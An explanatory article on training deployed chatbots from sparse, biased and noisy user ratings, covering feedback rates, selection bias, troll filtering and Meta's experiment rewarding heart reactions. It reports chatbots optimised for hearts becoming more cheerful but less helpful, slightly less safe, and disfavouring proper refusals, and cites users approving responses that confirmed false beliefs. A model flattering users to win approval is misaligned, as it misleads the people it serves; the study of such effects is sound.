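# Learning from sparse and noisy user feedback in deployed conversational systems

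## What feedback do users leave, and what is a missing label?

A deployed conversational system is a chatbot that people use for their own purposes, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or the assistant on a company's help pages. Most now run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a large body of examples and that its developer has trained further to give useful answers. For that further training, developers have relied heavily on paid annotators, who score or compare responses according to written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for using feedback from users instead, because annotators' priorities may differ from theirs. The person who asked a question also at least knows what the answer was for. But users rate very few of the answers they get. For nearly all of its logged conversations,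 which may number in the millions, a developer has no record of whether the answer satisfied the user, and it must decide how to treat the missing ratings before training on those conversations.

### Where a user can leave a judgement

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents that in May 2023, clicking either thumb icon under a ChatGPT reply opened a text box for comments, and users who asked for a second version of an answer could mark it as better, worse or the same. A year later, a thumbs-down brought up a list of ready-made complaints, and ChatGPT sometimes showed two answers side by side and asked the user to choose. In Meta AI, users can press and hold a message and pick a heart. Some research systems also invite users to write the reply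 that the chatbot should have given. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) works with such corrections alongside thumbs and complaints in the user's own words.

Even if the spreadsheet user touches none of these controls, what they do next can suggest whether the answer helped. If the formula looks right, they copy it and close the window. If it returns an error, they may paste the error back, rephrase the question, or type that the assistant has added up the wrong column. They may also start a new chat, try a rival assistant or write the formula by hand. Developers call the evidence they infer from these actions and messages implicit feedback. It is often ambiguous, because people copy formulas before testing them, and a rephrased question can mean either that the first answer was wrong or that the user has thought of something else. Researchers also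 differ in how they use the terms explicit and implicit. Han and colleagues, for example, call heart reactions implicit, although the user has to choose to press one.

And the user may simply read the reply and leave, in which case the log holds a question, an answer and nothing more.

### From records to training data

The most direct use of these records is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to be more likely to produce the responses that users liked or the corrections that they wrote. Corrections are especially useful because they show the model what to say, whereas a thumbs-down only marks a response to avoid.

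The other common method is to train a reward model, a second model that reads a conversation and a response and returns a score. If the feedback is thumbs or hearts, the developer trains the reward model as a classifier that estimates the probability of a positive rating. If the feedback is side-by-side choices, the developer usually trains it so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. The predicted probability that a user prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + exp(s_B − s_A)), where s_A and s_B are the two scores. The developer then trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes several responses to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Meta's work with hearts uses this method. Because the reward model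 scores responses that no user has seen, a mistaken pattern in a small set of ratings can affect everything the chatbot writes.

A little notation makes it possible to say what such a mistake consists of. Let X be a conversation together with the response to be judged. Following Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, two researchers at Cisco, let Y be 1 if the response was satisfactory and 0 if it was not, let R be 1 if the user gave feedback and 0 otherwise, and let F be the rating, which exists only when R = 1. The person who copied a working formula and left has Y = 1, R = 0 and no F. A missing label is the absent judgement on such a response. (A single yes-or-no Y is a simplification, since a formula can be right and the explanation beneath it useless.)

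Write q for the share of responses that are satisfactory, r+ for the rate at which satisfied users give feedback and r− for the rate at which dissatisfied users do. The ratio κ = r−/r+ measures how much readier dissatisfied users are to respond. The overall feedback rate is then

P(R = 1) = q·r+ + (1 − q)·r−

and it is this quantity, on the left, that companies can read off their logs. The logs do not separate the terms on the right.

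### Published feedback rates

There are few first-hand figures, and they come from different products. BlenderBot 3, now of historical interest, was a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied the logs of 372 developers who used Cider Chat, the assistant in Google's internal programming environment. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues give monthly counts for an Amazon chatbot that answers questions from a set of source articles. The paper is undated, but the months appear to be from 2025. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a range for production systems in general, but they take it from an earlier technical disclosure by Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*.

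| System | Period | What the figure counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | 2022 | Thumbs, per chatbot message | 5–6% | Shi and colleagues |
| Amazon chatbot | February | Thumbs, per question | 58 of 1,413 (4.1%) | Zhao and colleagues |
| Amazon chatbot | March | Thumbs, per question | 212 of 6,616 (3.2%) | Zhao and colleagues |
| Cider Chat (Google) | March–May 2025 | Thumbs, per turn | about 200 of 36,000 (0.6%) | Nam and colleagues |
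| Meta AI | Published 2025 | Love reactions, per message | about 0.1% | Han and colleagues |
| Unnamed production systems | Cited 2026 | Explicit feedback | 0.5–5% | Morandi and Viswanathan |

The feedback rate depends on whether turns or conversations are counted. Google's 200 or so ratings fell in about 120 of some 6,300 conversations, which is 0.6% of turns but 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues also excluded anyone who had made ten or fewer requests in the period, and occasional users may behave differently. Meta's 0.1% covers only hearts, but the product also has thumbs, so its total feedback rate is at least 0.1%. The Cisco range agrees with the Google and Amazon counts, but it should carry less weight because it is a second-hand summary.

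Surveys can make feedback seem more common than logs do. Of the 526 ChatGPT users Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed in May 2023, 76% had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and just over half of those said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. But Cooper and Zafiroglu sought people who had given feedback, and they asked about occasions of use, whereas rates from logs are calculated per message. Someone who rates one answer in every long session would therefore count as a regular rater in the survey, even though the logs would show ratings on few of their messages.

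Users react in their own words more often than they click a rating. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 485 of the first 1,000 in WildChat, both public collections of chatbot conversations. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a much lower figure from an earlier dataset, in which just under 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. Much of the gap probably arises because the 2024 paper leaves out single-exchange conversations, in which the user has no chance to react to the reply. At Google, Nam and colleagues detected approval or annoyance in about 8% of turns, roughly thirteen times the share with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

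### Why most users stay silent

Clicking a thumb takes only a second, but it interrupts what users are doing and gives them nothing in return, so they have little motivation to do it. Nam and colleagues attribute the sparsity of ratings to this lack of motivation. Even among the 152 respondents in Cooper and Zafiroglu's study who had taken the trouble to write comments in ChatGPT's feedback box, only 11% had received any follow-up from OpenAI.

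Dissatisfied users often try to get a better answer instead of rating the bad one. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong, and most began by repeating or rewording the request. One participant said, "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it". A new prompt may fix the problem at hand, which a thumbs-down cannot do. When rewording failed, participants restarted the conversation, switched to another model or finished the work themselves. Several found it hard to explain what was wrong. Those with little experience of using chatbots for complex tasks tended to give up, and most of them had not known that they could give feedback. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, but being unaware of the feedback controls was also the most common reason in the survey, given by 35% of the 78 respondents who had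 used none of ChatGPT's controls.

Satisfied users have even less reason to leave feedback. In the Google logs, about 7% of turns expressed negative sentiment and about 1% expressed positive sentiment. Nam and colleagues suggest that users may need to complain to get a better answer but don't need to say thanks. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), based on conversations that its authors annotated by hand, likewise reports frequent negative feedback in users' later messages and very little praise. Silence still doesn't show that a user was satisfied, because R = 0 both for the person whose formula worked and for the person who gave up and wrote their own.

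### Three ways for a label to be missing

How much missing feedback harms learning depends on why it is missing. The response propensity, P(R = 1 | X, Y), is the probability that a user gives feedback on a particular response. Statisticians classify missing data by what this probability depends on.

Labels are *missing completely at random* when the propensity is the same for every response. An assistant would meet this condition if it required a rating after one answer in fifty, chosen at random, and every user complied. Shi and colleagues created this condition artificially by taking a dataset of about 39,000 rated chatbot replies, keeping the ratings on a uniformly random 20% of the training portion, and hiding the rest. The rated responses are then a fair sample, so the developer loses only precision. Voluntary ratings are not missing in this way, which makes uniformly hidden labels an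 easier test of a method than deployment.

A weaker condition, confusingly called *missing at random*, lets the propensity vary with X, which the developer can see, but not with Y among responses with the same X. For example, the propensity may differ between tasks. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, cautions that different types of users also give feedback at different rates. If half of an assistant's traffic concerns code, where 60% of answers are satisfactory and users rate 4% of them, and half concerns letters, where 90% are satisfactory and users rate 1%, then 66% of all ratings are positive, although 75% of all answers were satisfactory. The developer can correct this by computing the positive share within each topic and averaging those shares, weighted by traffic. This works only if, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally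 likely to leave a rating. Morandi and Viswanathan write this condition as P(R | Y, c) = P(R | c), where c is the topic, and call it a strong assumption.

Their own counterexample is a user who needs to reset a password. If frustrated people in that group respond more readily than satisfied ones, the propensity depends on Y even after the topic is fixed, and the labels are *missing not at random*. If users rate honestly, so that F = Y, the positive share among ratings is

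P(F = 1 | R = 1) = q / (q + (1 − q)·κ)

With q = 0.8 and κ = 4, a system that satisfies four users in five collects as many thumbs down as thumbs up. Collecting ten times as many ratings would only measure the same even split more precisely. This is selection bias, the error that arises because rated responses differ systematically from unrated ones.

A developer also cannot infer κ from the ratings. At Amazon, only 10 of the 58 ratings in February were positive. For Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of the thumbs ratings in a sample of 42,857 from October 2024 were positive, and warns that the raters are self-selected. The Claude figure would result if 90% of answers were satisfactory and dissatisfied users were nearly three times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, or if 60% were satisfactory and dissatisfied users were about half as likely to leave one.

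### What a developer can do with an unrated response

The simplest way to handle unrated responses is to drop them and train only on rated ones. The model then learns P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1), the probability of satisfaction among users who leave ratings. This matches the probability among all users if labels are missing at random, but otherwise it may not.

A developer can instead treat missing feedback as disapproval. Han and colleagues in effect did this when they gave each Meta AI message in their training set a label of 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. A classifier trained on such labels estimates the probability that a user was pleased and chose to show it.

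A model can also predict the missing labels. In JUICER, a method by Shi and colleagues, a satisfaction classifier learns from the rated replies and then predicts whether the user was satisfied with each unrated reply.

The developer can also check the log for what the user did next, as Nam and colleagues did with the tone of follow-up prompts. This recovers judgements that users didn't record with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but about a third of the Google conversations consisted of a single prompt and so had no follow-up to read.

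## Who gives feedback, and how accurate is it?

Using only the rated responses can mislead a developer in two ways. The first is selection bias, because users don't rate a random sample of responses. The second is noise, where a rating (F) differs from what the user thought of the response (Y), perhaps because they pressed the wrong button or were amusing themselves. Developers can often reduce noise by collecting more ratings or discarding unreliable ones, but neither step corrects selection bias.

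### How selection distorts an average

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 responses in a week and 8,000 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 1% of the time, dissatisfied users rate 6% of the time, and everyone rates honestly.

| Users | Responses | Share rated | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 8,000 | 1% | 80 thumbs-up |
| Dissatisfied | 2,000 | 6% | 120 thumbs-down |
| All | 10,000 | 2% | 200, of which 40% positive |

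The developer sees only the 200 ratings and would conclude that the assistant satisfies users 40% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. This plain average of the ratings received is called the naive average. It is wrong here because selection divides the true odds of a satisfactory response, 4 to 1, by κ, which is 6 in this example. The resulting odds are 4 to 6, or 40%.

If the developer had picked 200 responses at random and obtained an honest rating for each, the measured approval would typically have been off by about 3 points, because the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028. Extra ratings reduce only this sampling error, so a bigger button that doubled both response rates would leave measured approval at 40%. The 200 voluntary ratings are about as accurate as a single response chosen at random. Scoring the whole system 100% if that one user was satisfied and 0% if not would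 give a root-mean-square error of √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 points, which is also the error in the voluntary ratings. A bigger button would help only if it drew in satisfied users in particular. If they also rated 6% of the time, 480 of 600 ratings, or 80%, would be positive.

Gaps this wide may well occur in practice. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose ratings were 34% positive, though they estimated its true quality at 83%. If the ratings were honest, dissatisfied users were between nine and ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. However, the 83% comes from a statistical correction, not a direct count. In their simulations, which used scores from the language model GPT-4 as the true quality, the uncorrected average was off by 25 to 43 points.

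The bias cancels out in month-to-month comparisons only if κ stays the same. If the assistant got worse, so that it satisfied only 75% of users, but κ fell from 6 to 3, approval would still rise from 40% to 50%. *Who's in Charge?* reports that the share of Claude's thumbs ratings that were positive rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Claude may have improved, but halving κ with no change in quality would produce almost exactly the same rise. Software development also made up a shrinking share of rated conversations over the period, possibly because better models gave programmers fewer failures to complain about.

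### Who rates, and who has already left

Few published studies compare people who rate chatbots with people who don't. The closest is a survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, in which daily ChatGPT users were more likely than others to have clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak, at 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demographic groups gave each type of feedback in similar proportions, except that the share of people who wrote comments differed by region.

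These results are weak evidence about response propensity. A daily user sees far more answers than an occasional one, and so is more likely to have clicked a thumb at least once even if both rate the same share of answers. The respondents were also early adopters, more than three quarters of them under 35, and Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited them partly through AI forums. A developer cannot estimate κ from a survey of this kind, because doing so requires knowing how satisfied users were with the answers they left unrated.

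Some dissatisfied users give no rating because they have stopped using the assistant. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied this at Apple in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, using logs from a smartphone voice assistant. They took one random interaction from each of about 14,000 users, had people label the assistant's response as helpful or unhelpful, and checked when each user came back. To make the two groups comparable, they weighted users by factors such as device, type of request and previous activity. An unhelpful response made users less likely to have returned. The gap was largest after about a day, at 3.2 percentage points, and was no longer statistically significant after a week.

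One bad answer has a small effect, but people who get many can gradually stop using the assistant for good. Xiu and colleagues followed a second sample of 5,000 users for six months and found that newcomers tended either to simplify their requests to suit the assistant or to give up. Both reactions make the assistant look better in the logs than it is, because failures become rarer as users leave or stop making the requests it handles badly. This selection works in the opposite direction to the running example, and it happens before anyone decides whether to rate an answer. Even if every remaining user rated every answer, the ratings would cover only the people who had stayed and the requests they still thought worth making.

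### What a wrong rating is

Now suppose that all 10,000 users rate but that, at random, one in ten presses the wrong thumb. Of the 8,000 satisfied users, 7,200 give a thumbs-up, and 200 of the dissatisfied users do so by mistake. Approval reads 74% instead of 80%. In general, if a share ε of ratings is wrong in this way, the positive share is

ε + (1 − 2ε)·q

which pulls every figure towards 50%. When the two faults occur together, noise can even hide some of the selection. With one wrong press in ten, the 200 voluntary ratings would contain 72 + 12 = 84 thumbs-up, or 42%. A developer who then identified and fixed every mistaken rating would get 40%, which is further from the truth.

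The standard way to reduce noise in ratings is to collect several for each response. If three people rate the same response and each independently errs 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time. But a chatbot usually writes a response once, for one person, so the response gets at most one rating.

For training, the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a classifier with enough data predicts probabilities between 10% and 90% instead of between 0% and 100%, but it still ranks better responses above worse ones. Selection also preserves the ranking if κ is 6 for every type of response, because it divides all the odds by 6. The ranking becomes unreliable when the errors, or the rate at which users give feedback, depend on what the response contains.

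Whether a rating counts as an error also depends on what the developer wants it to measure. Nam and colleagues point out that a programmer may be happy with code that is subtly incorrect, or annoyed by correct code that they don't understand. In either case the rating accurately reports satisfaction (F = Y) but is a poor guide to correctness. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to find complaints about justified refusals, and changed about 572 labels as a result, in a final collection of some 186,000.

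Users can also be satisfied with responses that don't benefit them. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory or dictating what to write to a partner. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's guidance and said they regretted it. Many users will have rated the advice before finding out how it turned out.

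### Amazon's study of 16 million rated answers

Few studies directly measure how often users' ratings are wrong, because someone has to judge the same answers again. Wang, Lauriola and Moschitti (2023) did this at Amazon in *Accurate Training of Web-based Question Answering Systems with Feedback from Ranked Users*. They collected 16 million ratings that users of a popular virtual assistant gave in 2022. The assistant answered questions with a sentence picked from the web, and each record contained the question, the answer, a positive or negative rating and an anonymous user identifier. They left out users who had rated fewer than four answers.

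Earlier researchers had mostly simulated noisy feedback, either by flipping correct labels at random or by hiring crowdworkers to act as users. Wang and colleagues argue that uniform flipping is unrealistic because real mistakes depend on the question and the person. For example, some users approve of a wrong answer because it sounds funny. A model with enough examples can average out random flips, but if users regularly reward funny wrong answers, more data will strengthen the model's preference for them.

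Since nobody could check millions of users by hand, the researchers ranked them automatically in two ways. One was to compare each user's ratings with the scores of a model trained on public data to recognise correct answers. The model scored each answer from −1 (surely wrong) to +1 (surely right), and the researchers multiplied this score by the user's rating, +1 for approval or −1 for disapproval. A user's reliability was the average of these products. For example, a user who approved of answers scored 0.9 and 0.8 and disapproved of one scored −0.7 would get 0.8. Disapproving of the first answer too would lower this to 0.2.

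The other way was to compare users with one another and give a low rank to those who often disagreed with the average rating. Users rarely asked the same question in the same words, so the researchers sorted similar questions into 50,000 groups and compared ratings within each group. More than 95% of the groups had at least 100 ratings.

Experts then judged samples of the rated answers. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when ratings and expert judgements always match and 0 when they are unrelated. Randomly chosen ratings scored 0.49. If good and bad answers were equally common and users erred equally often on both, this score would mean about a quarter of the ratings were wrong. In the ranking by agreement with the model, ratings from the top tenth scored 0.73 and those from the bottom tenth scored 0.36. Agreement with other users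 separated good raters from bad ones less well, with scores of 0.53 at the top and 0.38 at the bottom.

Lastly, the researchers tested whether the filtered ratings improved a question-answering model. They trained a smaller model on a large labelled dataset, then on user ratings, and finally on WikiQA, a small, carefully labelled set of questions with answers from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of WikiQA test questions for which the model ranked a correct answer first.

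| User ratings in the middle step | Correct answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| All | 86.1% |
| Random 10% | 85.9% |
| Top 10% by agreement with the model | 87.0% |
| Top 10% by agreement with other users | 84.6% |

Most of the improvement came from using the ratings at all. Filtering them by agreement with a larger model than the one being trained added another 0.9 points while using a tenth of the data. WikiQA has only 3,047 questions, so 0.9 points corresponds to fewer than thirty of them. The filter may also have helped partly by passing on the larger model's knowledge. Ratings from the users who agreed most with other users were less useful than ratings from users picked at random. Ratings were also no substitute for careful labels, since a model trained only on the 16 million ratings got 66.9%, against 75.5% for one trained only on WikiQA's roughly 29,000 labelled pairs.

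WikiQA measures whether an answer is correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering would make the assistant's users more satisfied. Filtering also doesn't correct for κ. If the most reliable tenth of users were still six times as likely to rate when dissatisfied as when satisfied, their naive average would be as misleading as everyone else's.

### Helpers and trolls

Some users give false feedback on purpose. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a test of how much damage such trolls do and whether software can find them. The task is to train a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from users. The researchers took messages that crowdworkers had labelled correctly and divided them among imaginary users, about ten each. In the main test, half of the users labelled every message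 correctly, and the other half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. The classifier was trained on only 200 messages and tested on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

To find the trolls, they split the training messages into several parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They repeated this until they had checked every label. They could then drop the labels that didn't match the model's predictions, drop every user with too many mismatches, or do both.

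| Method | Error, helpers only | Error, half trolls | Error, half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop disputed labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Dropping whole users discards the one label in five that a troll gets right, while checking labels one at a time ignores that trolls mislabel repeatedly. Combining the two methods worked much better than either alone. The combination removed 83% of the trolls' bad examples, but these made up only 54% of what it removed. With no trolls present, this over-removal raised the error from 4% to 5%.

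The gaslight trolls submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise as unsafe, and labelled them all safe. Every filter in the table made the results worse, probably because the model used for checking was trained on the same contaminated data. That data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the model's predictions tended to match the trolls' labels and sometimes contradicted the helpers'. A filter trained on users' own labels can't be relied on to find false labels that no other user's labels contradict.

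Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers had judged 31% of human messages in that deployment to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Software found the bad messages more accurately when it took the sender's other messages into account. The test did not cover false ratings, so it does not show how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from trolls. SafetyMix assumes that half of all users are trolls, a proportion chosen to make the problem hard.

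### When filtering removes real preferences

All of these filters treat disagreement as a sign of error. This is often reasonable for factual questions, since a user who repeatedly disagrees with a competent model about the capital of Australia is probably wrong. But questions of tone, length or how much to explain may have no correct answer, and a low score may only mean that the user wants something unusual.

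A user might always recognise correct answers but prefer long explanations, while nearly everyone else prefers short ones. If half of this user's ratings depend on correctness and half on length, they agree with the majority 50% of the time, as does someone who clicks at random. A filter based on overall agreement gives both the same score and discards them, and a model trained on the remaining ratings will be overconfident that everyone likes short answers. Scoring agreement on correctness and length separately would distinguish them, because the first user always agrees with the majority on correctness and never on length, whereas the random clicker agrees half the time on both.

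Judging feedback by its agreement with a model is also risky because users may have information the model lacks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares responses that a language model revised with and without access to a user's complaint. The versions informed by the complaint fixed the user's problem more often, yet in most settings an LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare the two) chose the uninformed versions. Fixing the problem may have made the responses worse in other respects, which could explain the judge's choices. But if its choices didn't reflect what the user had asked for, a filter based on them would discard the feedback that a developer most needs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem in their own method, which favours easy questions that the model already understands. Answers that the model scores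 near zero add almost nothing to a user's estimated reliability, so people who ask about difficult or ambiguous matters tend to rank low however carefully they rate.

Filtering by user also requires several ratings from each person, which sparse feedback seldom provides. In the study by Nam and colleagues, 372 Google developers left about 200 ratings in total over nine weeks, so at most about 50 of them can have left four or more. Amazon's minimum of four ratings would therefore have excluded at least six out of seven of those developers before the filter assessed their reliability, leaving only the most frequent raters.

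## What does a model learn if silence counts as disapproval?

Filtering shrinks an already small set of ratings, but counting silence as disapproval lets a developer use the whole log. Han and colleagues labelled Meta AI's messages 1 if they had a heart, or Love reaction, and 0 if they did not, then tested the resulting chatbots on live users.

### What the score measures

Suppose that only satisfied users press the heart. A response then gets a 1 only if it satisfies its user and that user also chooses to react, so

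P(R = 1, F = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X) · r+(X)

Here r+(X) is the rate at which satisfied users react to that response. A classifier trained on these labels estimates the left-hand side. Its training penalty is −log s for each 1 and −log(1 − s) for each 0, where s is its score, and the average penalty is lowest when s equals the share of 1s among responses of that kind. The labels don't show how much of that share is due to satisfaction and how much to readiness to react.

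Suppose 10,000 people see response A, which satisfies 90% of them, and 0.1% of the satisfied users react. Another 10,000 see response B, which satisfies 60%, but 0.3% of its satisfied users react.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, pressed the heart (label 1) | 9 | 18 |
| Satisfied, stayed silent (label 0) | 8,991 | 5,982 |
| Dissatisfied (label 0) | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Score the classifier learns | 0.09% | 0.18% |

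The classifier scores B twice as high as A, although B dissatisfies four times as many people. Nine in ten of A's 0 labels come from people who liked it.

If response A satisfies 90% of users and response B satisfies 60%, B still scores higher whenever its satisfied users are more than 1.5 times as likely to react as A's. Satisfaction can't exceed 100%, so reasonably good responses can't differ much in how many users they satisfy. Reaction rates start from a fraction of a percent and can easily differ by a factor of two or three. Among good responses, the score may therefore depend more on what prompts people to react than on what satisfies them.

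The ranking is still correct if satisfied users react to every response at the same rate. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of methods for data with no known negatives, explains that the scores are then proportional to the true probabilities of satisfaction. The ranking is also correct if satisfied users react more readily to the responses that satisfy more people. Neither condition holds for A and B. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that likewise multiplied the probability of satisfaction by the probability that a satisfied user reacts. Reward models that counted silence as disapproval explained only 12%, 15% and 55% of the variance in the true labels of three datasets.

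### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and related to whether people kept using the chatbot. To check the link to continued use, they compared the feedback new users gave on their first day with whether those users were still active between 8 and 14 days later. Their regression controlled for other differences between users, including how many prompts they sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

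Users whose share of responses with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. A difference of the same size in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Hearts had the strongest link with retention, but it was modest. If half of all new users stay, 8% higher odds would mean about 52% do. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference for a reaction that users leave on one message in a thousand.

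The regression compares users rather than the responses the classifier has to compare. Users who press hearts may have liked the chatbot more from the start. If so, getting other users to press hearts more often would not keep those users any longer.

### Training the classifier

A random sample of a million Meta AI messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts. Han and colleagues instead assembled a million examples, 100,000 of which had one. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest prompt, the response and a label. The label was 1 if the response received a heart and 0 otherwise, so a thumbs-up counted the same as a thumbs-down or silence.

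Adding hearts this way inflates the scores without changing their order. Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so responses A and B would score roughly 9% and 17%. The researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 language model on these examples and called the result P[Love].

P[Love] was never trained on two answers to the same prompt, because each user reacts within their own conversation. Han and colleagues tested whether this mattered using a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had chosen between pairs of responses. They kept one response from each pair at random and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on the single responses was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the pairs. This is good evidence that single responses are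 enough to learn a ranking. But in this experiment a 0 always meant that an annotator had rejected the response, whereas most 0s in Meta's data meant only that the user hadn't reacted.

### How well it predicts hearts

Counting silence as 0 is correct if the aim is only to predict hearts, since a response without a heart did not get one. P[Love] predicted hearts well when Han and colleagues tested it on 5,000 conversations later than any in its training data. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy may have come from recognising the type of conversation, because hearts were concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

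It did even better at comparing whole chatbots. The researchers took ten earlier versions of Meta's model, none of them trained to get more hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average P[Love] score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts it received when Meta tested it on live users. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Errors on individual responses largely cancel out over 10,000 prompts.

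A developer can use such a score before a release to catch a new version that users will like less. Han and colleagues recommend this, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety, because P[Love] mainly measures positive tone. They found that it was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones. They describe hearts as a practical proxy for users' true satisfaction, which they do not claim to optimise. The 0.95 correlation can't show how good a proxy hearts are, because both quantities it compares are about hearts.

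### What happened when Meta optimised for hearts

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. For each prompt the model wrote four responses, and training favoured the one that a reward model scored highest. Besides P[Love], the researchers used a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model, both trained on annotators' comparisons. Each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on P[Love] was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version.

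Picking the best of four responses to the same prompt removes part of the bias. If users' readiness to react depended only on the topic, it would be the same for all four responses, and the one most likely to satisfy the user would score highest. The remaining bias comes from features of the response that make satisfied users more likely to press the heart.

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

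| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With a baseline rate of 0.1%, the increases are about 100 and 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 95% intervals are about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but some users probably press many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger. That matters little for the 28% increase but could make the 9.7% increase indistinguishable from chance. P[Love] also remained a fair predictor after the model was trained against it. Its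 average score rose by 18% and 33%, both within the intervals for the live results.

Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues put the loss at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful. If these scores are on the scale used in training, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. Safety violations rose by just over one percentage point in both versions. Han and colleagues judged the moderate version a reasonable compromise.

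The added hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their average length barely changed. Some of this probably helped users, since a warmer reply may be better for someone who wants comfort. A user with a broken spreadsheet has less to gain from warmth and is less likely to press a heart, whatever the answer.

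### Proper refusals score badly

P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to refusals even when refusing was right, because users seldom react warmly to them. Users may also be less satisfied with refusals, as well as less ready to react. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of correct answers, false answers and refusals. They were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. These refusals were for lack of knowledge, and people may feel differently when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. Still, many proper refusals would probably score low even if every user's satisfaction were recorded perfectly.

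Han and colleagues tried to remove such cases from the training data with a simple safety classifier, but it made little difference. They kept the data almost unfiltered and relied on the safety reward model to counteract the problem.

*WildReward* had far more success with a similar correction. Correcting its few hundred complaints about justified refusals raised one reward model's accuracy on a test of proper refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also lowered accuracy from 97% to 72% on harmless requests, where the reward model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal.

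The two results may differ because the labels recorded different things. A complaint about a refusal is a distinct error that a developer can find and reverse. In Meta's data, a refusal without a heart looks like nearly every other message, and deleting it gives the classifier no example of a refusal that deserves a high score.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

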